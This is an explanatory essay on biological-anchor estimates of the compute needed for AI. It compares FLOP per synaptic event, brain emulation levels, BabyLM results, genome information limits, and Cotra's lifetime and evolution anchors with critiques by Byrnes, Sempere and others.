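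*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews further evidence that human neurons are more complex than rat neurons. In simulations, a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron of the same type. Artificial networks of every depth tested also imitated the rat neuron better. A compute estimate based on rat neurons may therefore be too low for human ones, though the ratio of 25 to 14 is much smaller than the 1,200-fold difference between two imitations of the same rat neuron.

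Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might not add much to the compute needed, because they form a tree and a neuron therefore cannot have more branches that combine inputs than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrated this with a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the total. If an addition takes one FLOP and the function takes ten, the neuron takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises this to 1,120 FLOP. The tree shape limits any such increase to about elevenfold.

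A computer simulating a neuron with 1,000 synapses may not need to process every input at every step. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond. A program that processes only the spikes that arrive would use one FLOP to add that input, but recalculating the neuron's 100 branches every millisecond would take another 1,000 FLOPs. The program could avoid much of that computation if it didn't have to recalculate every branch each time.

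The value of a synaptic event can also depend on the neuron that receives it. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports that the benefit of matching a neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neuron is. It uses networks of ELM neurons because researchers can vary each neuron's complexity without changing the wiring.

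A count of spikes also leaves out the brain's wider chemical signals and whatever glia contribute. Glia are non-neuronal cells, about as numerous as neurons, that may help process information as well as keep the brain running. Carlsmith reasoned that chemistry inside a cell affects how well the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out or summarise most of it. For a chemical that reaches thousands of cells and lasts for seconds, a model might need only one number for the whole group.

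Simulating changes in the synapses themselves could take much more computation, depending on the brain's learning rules. If a computer had to update 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, it would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second even when no neurons were firing. If synapses change only when spikes arrive, learning might add just a few FLOP to each event.

### Simulating a mechanism and doing its job

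The largest figures in this literature are estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives estimates for different levels of detail. The last column below shows these estimates, as Carlsmith and AI Impacts report them, divided by 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | FLOP per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
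| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 10⁸ |
| Chemical reactions in cells | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁹ |

According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants at a workshop on brain emulation considered the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s the most plausible. Carlsmith notes that the poll was informal and that the participants were far from a random sample of experts.

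The top and bottom rows differ by 28 orders of magnitude because simulating smaller parts takes more computation, not because a single quantity is uncertain. Any physical object has a similar range. For example, the 6502 chip, which powered the Apple II and other early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors and takes at least two clock cycles to add two small numbers. A simulation that updates every transistor once per cycle needs 7,000 updates to reproduce the addition. One that calculates each transistor's current 1,000 times per cycle, at 10 FLOP per calculation, needs 70 million FLOP. A programmer with the chip's manual can get the same answer with one addition.

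The programmer can do this because the manual explains what the chip is for, but brains have no manual, and it is hard to write one by studying the parts. Carlsmith describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502. They could observe and alter anything in it, and they found interesting patterns, but they could not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. Researchers who don't know what a circuit is for cannot be sure which details to leave out, so their models may need a great deal of computation even if the brain's job takes little.

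When researchers know what a neuron or circuit does, they can sometimes reproduce its function much more simply. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect dodge approaching objects seems to use the detailed behaviour of its dendrites to perform a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer can do directly. A group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produces rhythms that control muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give nearly the same rhythm, so a model does not have to copy any one combination exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, pointed out that the cells' biology also helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models cannot do. A model can therefore look adequate because nobody has tested it on everything the circuit does.

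In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali asks whether general intelligence might require simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky's own character concedes that copying a particular person might need extra detail, but finds it very implausible that every molecular flow is useful for intelligence in general. This is a sound reason not to use the bottom rows of the table to estimate what AI needs, but it doesn't help us choose among the upper rows.

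K. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about advanced technology, tried to avoid the choice by comparing AI systems for tasks such as speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith gave less weight to such estimates because it is unclear how much computation a machine needs to do everything a brain region does, and whether the rest of the brain is similar.

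### Worms and flies

A complete working model of a small nervous system would show how much detail a simulation needs, because researchers could simplify the model until it failed. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious candidate because it has 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate it. In 2020, Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Open Philanthropy that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces.

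This failure is not evidence that each synaptic event takes a lot of compute to reproduce. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of all 302 of the worm's neurons would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. Even modelling each neuron with one of Beniaguev's seven-layer networks would use only about 6 percent of one V100 chip. State of Brain Emulation 2025, a report by neuroscientists and other researchers, concludes that the main barrier to better models is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. It also compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent connections well, but that researchers have done little to check them against behaviour.

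Brain models have improved since 2020. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, worm models that include a body and the real wiring now reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce known circuit dynamics. A fly has about 140,000 neurons. Simulating them all as integrate-and-fire units would take less than 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a V100 can do. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these simplify the biology, and their size does not show that they can do what a brain does.

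Some neuroscientists think a wiring diagram is not enough to model a brain. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes mapping the worm's molecules as well as its connections, to learn how the molecules give each neuron its properties. If the proposal is right, building a model will take far more data, but running it may not take far more computation. Researchers might have to measure thousands of molecules to find the strength of a synapse, then represent that strength with a single number.

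### Slow neurons and fast chips

Yudkowsky thought that a mind could need fewer FLOP/s than a brain, partly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception, such as recognising a face, must take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

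A fast processor can perform 1,000 parallel operations one after another without increasing the total number of operations. A large group of slow processors cannot always do the reverse, because in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. If a task consists of a billion such steps, a processor that completes a billion steps per second finishes in one second. A network limited to 100 steps per second would need almost four months, however many neurons it had. To finish sooner, it would have to use a different method, such as looking up stored answers, and might perform far more operations in total. Yudkowsky gives the example of running a spreadsheet on a computer limited to 100 cycles per second. The computer might need a billion processors to make the spreadsheet usable, even though a spreadsheet does not inherently require that much computation.

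He is right about the asymmetry, but AI developers can exploit only part of it. A V100 reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by performing tens of thousands of operations in every clock cycle, so a program that does one thing at a time uses almost none of its capacity. GPT-3 processes each token through 96 layers, each with several steps, which is not vastly more than the 100-step rule allows a brain. Chips and brains therefore work in broadly similar ways for quick perception, and the asymmetry gives little reason to expect a very low number of FLOP per synaptic event. But for long chains of exact reasoning, a synaptic event could be equivalent to far less than one FLOP.

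Yudkowsky thinks computers can easily imitate noisy, imprecise operations, but a brain would need more synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly than a chip needs transistors. The estimates Carlsmith collected for the information in a synapse's strength range from less than one bit to about five. He guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP.

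A chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. A V100 performs about eight times as many operations per second when multiplying 16-bit numbers as it does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Two forecasters could therefore agree that a synaptic event is worth one operation and still disagree eightfold about how many chips match a brain, because they assume different precisions. When a task needs exact answers, one FLOP can replace the work of many unreliable synapses, so counting one operation per synaptic event can overstate the compute needed.

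### Silence and memory

Most synapses are silent most of the time. A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second receives no spike in at least 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives can add the weight with one FLOP. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond performs 1,000 to 10,000 updates per spike, nearly all of them when no spike has arrived. Chips built for dense networks similarly waste work when they multiply by zero, although some newer designs try to skip those multiplications.

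Carlsmith's estimate assumes that a computer can take advantage of this silence, has enough memory, and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. These are demanding assumptions. At one byte per synapse, a brain's weights take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. The larger version of the V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights would take about 3,000 to 30,000 chips, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation requires at most 1,000.

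Moving the weights is also slow. A V100 can fetch about 900 billion bytes per second from its separate memory. If it fetches a one-byte weight, adds it once and discards it, it performs at most 9 × 10¹¹ additions per second, less than 1 percent of its peak. An event counted as one FLOP then takes as long as about 110 FLOPs at peak speed. When training language models, engineers get around this by using each weight for many tokens before fetching the next. A computer simulating a single brain would have only one stream of events, so it would have little opportunity to reuse weights this way.

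AI Impacts based its estimate on communication instead of arithmetic. It compared how often signals pass between the brain's neurons with how fast eight supercomputers could follow links in a large network. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as those machines, it performs between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least ten times Cotra's figure. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratios are similar, and a brain that stores its weights inside its synapses could easily have a different one.

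A shortage of memory can increase the number of FLOP a simulation uses for each synaptic event. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of a human brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step, which required extra arithmetic.

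## Whether brains and gradient descent spend computation alike when they learn

If everyone agreed on how many FLOP to count for each synaptic event, forecasters could add up the computation a brain performs during childhood. They would still have to show that the brain uses that computation for something like training.

### What each total includes

All the forward and backward passes over stored data in a training run serve to adjust the model's parameters, but a child's brain has to keep her alive while she learns. Its total computation includes the spikes that control her breathing, keep her upright when she walks and continue while she sleeps, and nobody knows how to separate those from the activity involved in learning. Neuroscientists have not found a separate backward pass in the brain, so Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has to cover both acting and learning.

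These mismatches are small compared with the gap between the lifetime and evolution totals, which are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If nine tenths of a brain's activity contributed nothing to learning, leaving it out would lower the lifetime total by one order of magnitude. The backward pass triples the compute for each token, which is about half an order of magnitude.

Brains and training runs also differ in how often they make changes. During most of GPT-3's training, the computer averaged its corrections over about three million tokens before changing any parameter, so it changed them only about 100,000 times. Averaging removes much of the noise in the corrections. A child cannot average the lessons of a million simultaneous conversations, yet she often learns from a single example. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), an essay about how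 cheap training might become, called it a mystery how brains learn so quickly without such averaging.

### How backpropagation assigns credit

Any of a network's parameters may contribute to a mistake, and working out how much each one contributed is called credit assignment. An engineer could do this by changing each parameter slightly in turn, rerunning the network each time and measuring how much the error changes. For GPT-3, this would take about 175 billion forward passes. Backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass, gets the same information with about as much computation as two forward passes.

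A network with only two parameters shows how. An input of 2 passes through a connection of strength 0.5, so the middle unit has the value 1. That value passes through a connection of strength 3, so the output is 3. The correct output is 5. If we measure the error as half the square of the difference, small increases in the output reduce it at a rate of 2 per unit.

- Raising the second connection by a small amount raises the output by the same amount times the middle unit's value, 1. The error therefore falls at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2.
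- Raising the first connection raises the middle unit by the input, 2, and the second connection then multiplies that by 3. The error falls at a rate of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

The first connection should therefore change six times as much as the second. To calculate the correction for the first connection, the computer had to use the strength of the second. In a deep network, it repeats this at every layer, working back from the output.

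A computer can look up any parameter it needs, but a synapse has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse on a different cell further along. Axons carry spikes in one direction, so strict backpropagation would need a return path whose connections always matched the forward ones in strength. That path would also have to carry positive and negative errors without disturbing the signals the neurons were already sending. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) accepts that it is hard to see how the cortex could do this, although the cortex has plenty of feedback connections.

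They proposed that feedback changes the activity of neurons instead of delivering errors. In the example, feedback from the output might push the middle unit from 1 to 1.3, closer to a value that would have given the right answer. The adjustment to the first synapse then depends on how its own neuron's activity changed. Because the activity rose, the synapse should get stronger. Differences like this can approximate the corrections of backpropagation using only information available at the synapse.

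Other proposals relax different requirements. In feedback alignment, the return path has fixed random strengths. If the return connection in the example had a strength of 1 instead of 3, the first connection's correction would be 4 instead of 12, too small but in the right direction. A negative strength would give the wrong direction at first, but during training the forward connections tend to shift until they roughly agree with the feedback. In predictive coding, each layer sends a prediction of the activity in the layer below, and the neurons pass back only the error in that prediction. The activity has to settle over several rounds before the synapses change, so simulating this on a computer usually takes more arithmetic per example than backpropagation.

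Lillicrap and his colleagues also suggest that evolution would "favour getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" that efficient learning requires (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*). This is plausible because testing synapses one at a time would take an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't show which approximation the brain uses or how good it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a coauthor of the paper, had worked on the problem for a long time. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that a few years before deep networks became dominant in AI, he told an unofficial conference meeting that he thought he had worked out how the brain works, a claim he had also made a year earlier.

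Proving that brains follow gradients would not make their FLOP comparable with a training run's, because two learners can both move in the right direction and still need very different amounts of experience. Cotra suggested that people learn faster than gradient descent because they use reasoning to decide what a piece of information should change, whereas gradient descent applies the same rule to every data point. For example, someone who reads once that a shop has moved stops going to the old address.

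### Equal FLOP, unequal data

The gap between how much text language models train on and how much a person can read has grown since GPT-3. At about three tokens a second without a break, a person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, 160,000 years to read Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, and 180,000 years to read Trinity Large's 17 trillion.

Children hear far less language than Apertus was trained on. BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on an amount of language typical of human development, which the organisers cap at 100 million words. Apertus's training tokens come to roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

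By Cotra's figure, a brain performs about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in its first ten years, almost exactly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The third row of this table describes a baseline model from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025). The model has about 120 million parameters, and they trained it on ten passes through its data.

| Learner | Different words met | FLOP | FLOP per word |
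|---|---|---|---|
| Child aged ten | About 10⁸ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-3 | About 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²³ | 10¹² |
| BabyLM baseline | 10⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

The child and GPT-3 used the same number of FLOP, but GPT-3 encountered about 2,000 times as many words. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the compute totals alone. However, the child's computation also went into seeing, moving and everything else she did, and a different estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would make the totals unequal.

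By the scaling rules of 2020, a child's combination of heavy computation per word and little data is very unusual. A network that used 3 × 10¹⁵ training FLOP on each word would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in a brain. Cotra's formula calls for about 10¹⁵ data points to train a network that large. If every second of a child's first ten years counts as a data point, the child gets 3 × 10⁸, about three million times fewer. Either learning in brains scales very differently or brains start with a great deal already in place, and either would make a childhood unlike the training runs Cotra extrapolated from.

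Counting only words may be unfair to children, who also take in data through their eyes. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a person receives 10¹⁶ bits through the retina by age 30. He put the training data of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, at 10¹³ bits. He also thought that successful learners, artificial or not, receive an amount of data similar in size to what they can store. His figures give about ten bits received per bit of storage for the brain and five for Chinchilla, so by this measure people are not short of data. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, and people who are blind from birth still learn to talk fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

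Some programs use more computation to make up for having less data. One commenter noted that DeepMind's Atari-playing programs need about 100 million frames to match a person, roughly a thousand times as much play as the person needs. EfficientZero, a later program, still learns from a large number of frames, but it needs far fewer from the real game because it uses computation to simulate most of them itself.

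### What BabyLM models have learned

The BabyLM contest limits how many words a model trains on and how often it repeats them. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that it does not limit FLOP. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the 2026 limits for the main English track as 100 million words of distinct text and a billion words in total, counting repetitions. The limits for the smaller English track are a tenth of these.

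The models do best at grammar. The BLiMP test pairs sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. In 2025, some models in the 100-million-word track scored about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding. Charpentier and colleagues also report that models trained on 100 million words are well behind children at pragmatics, which includes working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

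Basic knowledge of the world is harder still. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a paper on an entry to the 2026 contest, reports a score of 59.54 on EWoK, a test of such knowledge on which guessing scores 50. That was the highest score in the 100-million-word track when the paper appeared. Progress in this track has been uneven, since no new entry in 2025 had a higher average score on the language tasks than the design that won in 2024.

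Some evidence also suggests that the models learn words in a different order from children. The contest compares the age at which children learn each word with the point in training at which a model learns it. The official GPT-2 baseline in the 2026 contest showed a negative correlation, so it tended to learn earlier the words that children learn later. One of the models in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* showed no reliable correlation.

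Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, doubt that the contest reproduces a child's situation. A model trained ten times on the same 100 million words gets more practice than a child who hears them once. The organisers had defended repetition by saying that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues found no justification for treating the two as equivalent. The 2025 winner of the smaller track's language tasks trained on no speech addressed to children. Using more childlike data has mixed effects on scores, and presenting simple sentences before complex ones does not consistently help.

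The contest has matched a child's data but not her compute. The baseline in the table used about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A brain does that much computation in 20 minutes by Cotra's figure, and a ten-year-old's brain has done about 270,000 times as much. The low scores therefore don't show that gradient descent would fail if it had both a child's data and a child's compute. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between FLOP and scores in the two text-only tracks, which suggests that extra compute may not help much. But the largest totals entrants reported were around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the pattern may not hold with four orders of magnitude more compute.

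### What training might correspond to

Researchers' explanations for why neural networks need more data than brains depend on which part of biological history they compare to training. If training corresponds to a lifetime, a network with random parameters corresponds to a newborn. The network's need for more data then means that gradient descent is worse at learning than the brain, or that a newborn is not much like a random network.

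If training corresponds to evolution, a newborn is like a network that has finished training. Growing up would then correspond to in-context learning, in which a trained network learns a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. The few hundred million words a person encounters should then be compared with what a model reads after training. The trillions of training tokens should be compared with the experience of all that person's ancestors. Cotra's argument for meta-learning relies on a similar idea, that evolution shaped animals to learn well. Dogs can learn over months to guide blind people, although nothing in their ancestral environment required it.

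The contest organisers found some support for this comparison when they tried to replace part of their testing with in-context tasks. They gave up because models trained on so little data could not reliably learn in context. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 20 times the number of words a child hears growing up. A child can learn new words from a few examples long before hearing that many, so if this ability is the same kind as in-context learning, she did not get it from the words she heard.

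In 2020, however, in-context learning was a poor substitute for the learning a person does in childhood. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and 100 million words would fill about 65,000 such inputs. Cotra observed that most of the tasks GPT-3 picked up from examples required no new learning, because a person could do them in under a minute from the description alone.

A training run could also combine part of what evolution does with part of what a person does by learning over a lifetime. A language model has to acquire both general ways of learning, which a person largely inherits, and facts such as the capital of France, which a person learns in life. In-context learning would then resemble what happens later in life, when someone with a general education starts a new job. On this view, training compute corresponds to neither biological total and would fall somewhere between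 evolution and a single brain on Yudkowsky's scale.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the work differently, between a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like an untrained network, and a steering subsystem, which guides what the brain learns. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, which are measures of error or success, to train different parts of the cortex. On this view, a genome resembles the code that engineers write before a training run, and a lifetime resembles the run itself. Evolution's computation then corresponds to the engineers' research, and the amount of computation this research needs depends on how quickly they can write good code.

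### How much a genome can pass on

The size of the genome limits what evolution can contribute in any of these accounts. Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them do some things immediately and learn others very quickly. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning by gradient descent.

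But a genome has no room for a complete wiring diagram. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and it takes 33 bits to pick out one of them. If each neuron connects to 3,000 others, a full list of connections takes

10¹⁰ × 3,000 × 33 bits ≈ 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, more than 100,000 times fewer than a list of the brain's connections would require. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of such a list.

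This limit is evidence against equating a newly trained network with a newborn's brain. Stored at 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits, over 450 times the size of the genome. Evolution could not have passed on that much information through the genome, so either much of what a network learns in training corresponds to what people learn after birth, or the network stores it very inefficiently.

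Innate knowledge may still be important despite this limit. A short rule can produce a large structure, just as a few lines of code can draw a detailed pattern, and a rule as simple as "pay attention to faces" could save an infant a lot of searching. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky argued that children must have innate constraints on grammar because the sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars. Language models seem to learn grammar without such constraints, which weakens his conclusion. But Bazin and colleagues note that these models typically train on trillions of words, and Chomsky's argument is about children, who don't hear that many.

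If Zador is right that innate structure explains why people learn so quickly, then a count of the computation in a lifetime leaves out an essential ingredient. Engineers would have to discover an equivalent. The genome may encode this structure in a few hundred megabytes, but that size does not indicate how much searching they would need to do, just as a short password can take years to guess.

### Byrnes's case for cheap training

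Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argued in an essay that it deserves much more if human intelligence depends mainly on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and if people could understand that algorithm and will eventually work it out before anyone builds transformative AI by another route. Nobody understands such an algorithm yet, and Byrnes did not fully believe these assumptions or offer evidence for them in the essay. He argued that if they hold, there is at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost under $10 million, and a similar chance that industrial systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

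His figure starts from Cotra's lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP, which she estimated would cost about $10 million in 2019. He rejected her reasons for raising that figure. He argued that a program that learns the way a brain does should need about as much data as a brain, however much other networks need. He also argued that the cost could be low even though no company had trained such a model, because no company could run an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

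He also accused Cotra of counting inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate already converts the brain's activity into operations on a chip. At five billion FLOP per joule, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000, on the grounds that human products are generally worse than natural ones, would give 200 megawatts, which he considered absurd. A commenter replied that a modern AI chip can reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 250 watts. Byrnes agreed that his figure was probably too pessimistic, but the correction doesn't affect his argument about double counting.

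Whether Cotra counted twice depends on what her factor of 1,000 is for. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP would be enough to do what a brain does if the engineers knew how. Cotra added her factor to allow for engineers who don't know how and have to use a worse method. Byrnes can drop that allowance because he assumes the brain's method is known, but a forecaster who rejects that assumption has to keep it.

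Byrnes thought the compute needed might be well below 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, if 30 neurons in a ring produce a rhythm, a programmer can replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. He also thought 30 years of experience was more than necessary, since some 15-year-olds program better than most adults. He expected researchers to settle most details in small experiments and then need only one or two full training runs, as he believed had happened with GPT-3.

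Time could be a limit even if compute is cheap. Training AlphaStar took 10²³ FLOP and 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days on the same hardware, provided that the new algorithm could use many chips at once. One commenter thought time would not be a problem, because developers can run thousands of copies of a learner in parallel and combine what they find. Byrnes asked whether ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old could spend an hour on ten different activities and then merge into one model that had learned all ten. He was cautiously optimistic but thought some subjects have to be learned in order, since nobody learns exponentiation before multiplication. If merging works, it shortens the training run without reducing the total FLOP.

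The most important objection in the comments was to the assumptions. A reader agreed that the conclusions followed from them but asked why anyone should believe that the algorithm is understandable, or that researchers will find it before another approach succeeds. Byrnes replied that he was arguing only that the assumptions lead to the conclusion. He also granted that if the algorithm were hopelessly complicated, developers would need an automated search to find one that worked. The cost would then be much more uncertain, and the cheap final run would no longer be the main expense. His case therefore covers only the cost of training once the algorithm has been discovered.

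### Results that would separate these views

BabyLM suggests a fairly direct test of whether a lifetime's computation is the right comparison for AI training. Researchers could give a network a child's data and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, instead of the 10¹⁸ they have used for a baseline. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra assumed for 2020, the training would cost about $3 million. If a network of ordinary design learned language as well as a ten-year-old, a childhood's computation would be enough to learn language without much help from evolution. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack innate structure, a better learning rule or a body.

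A network that reads the same text thousands of times tends to memorise it, so it is hard to spend so much computation usefully on so few words. One option is to run the same layers repeatedly, as *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes. In the 10-million-word track, its 12-million-parameter model scored 71.2 on BLiMP in July 2026, compared with 71.7 for an official baseline with 31 million parameters and 65.2 for another with 124 million. The looped model did slightly worse than the larger baselines on several other tests, so the extra computation made up for missing parameters more clearly than for missing data.

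The comparison between training and evolution would gain support if a trained network could learn an unfamiliar job in context as quickly as a person, and if networks of the same design with less varied training could not. That would show that the varied training produced the ability to learn. Researchers could then try to compress the network to the size of a genome, about 750 megabytes, and give it the 100 million words a child hears. If it still learned quickly, evolution's contribution would look like a compact starting point that engineers could reuse, with the rest learned within a lifetime.

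Byrnes's view would be confirmed if someone worked out how the cortex learns and wrote a program that reached adult human ability with 10²⁴ FLOP or less. It is much harder to refute, because until somebody finds the algorithm, both he and his critics would expect to see no brain-like AI that learns with so little compute.

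## Whether evolution's search can be counted in FLOP

If nobody works out how brains learn, developers could still search for a design automatically, as natural selection did. Cotra gave her evolution anchor 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. The anchor is an upper bound on the necessary compute only if it includes everything that evolution's search required.

### Counting worms

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and the computation each one performs:

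10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶.

The other two numbers are for nematodes, small worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all of them. By her figures, seven billion human brains perform almost as much, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The totals are close because a human brain does 100 billion times as much computation as a worm's, and there are more than 100 billion worms for every person.

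But large human populations are recent. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the population before agriculture at under ten million. At Cotra's rate, their brains performed at most 10²² FLOP/s in total, a thousandth of the nematodes' total.

Insects could have anywhere from a tenth as many neurons in total as nematodes to three times as many. Shulman and Bostrom estimated 10²⁴ by giving each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000. They meant this estimate to be high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Nematodes, with about 300 neurons each, have 3 × 10²³ in total. Leaving insects out therefore probably changes Cotra's total by less than an order of magnitude.

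Which organisms' computation to count matters more. The last common ancestor of humans and nematodes lived more than 500 million years ago, so most nematode computation happened on a branch that does not lead to us. Cotra used the nematode as a model of our "average ancestor". Counting only our actual ancestors' computation would probably give a much lower total, because for most of the time since that split they were vertebrates, with far smaller populations than nematodes.

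### Why other writers give larger totals

The 10⁴³ operations in Yudkowsky's dialogue are a hundred times Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. The figure does not come from her report. Yudkowsky has a character, an unnamed person on the internet, state it, and says in a footnote that he had forgotten the exact number and remembered only that it was "10^40-something". In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander then gave 10⁴³ as the value of Cotra's anchor. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 10⁴⁵, with no derivation. Neither number reflects a new count of animals, and 10⁴¹ is the one to use for Cotra's method.

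A forecaster can reach a much larger total by assuming that neurons take more computation to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that there are 10²⁵ neurons in the world at any time and asked what computer could simulate a billion years of them in one year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the detail of the simulation. Over the 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, that comes to a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. (The low end looks like a slip, since the inputs they list give a figure a thousand times higher.)

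The total is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, their figure for a very simple model. Cotra's figure for a worm works out to only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Disagreements about how much compute it takes to reproduce a synaptic event therefore affect this anchor too.

### The missing environment

In 2022, Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. Evolution took place in a real environment, but a developer re-running it on a computer would have to simulate one, just as a program that learns Go by playing needs a simulated board. Ahuja and Schmidt review this and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme. They report that Jennifer Lin would also count the compute needed to simulate the bodies that connect the brains to their surroundings.

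Sempere suggested using two existing simulations to estimate the compute needed to simulate an environment for evolution. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for the whole of evolutionary history would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A computer that models the Earth's atmosphere would need 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP. But that hardware runs Minecraft for one player, and a model of the atmosphere contains no food or predators, so neither figure is the compute needed to simulate a world in which 10²¹ animals could evolve.

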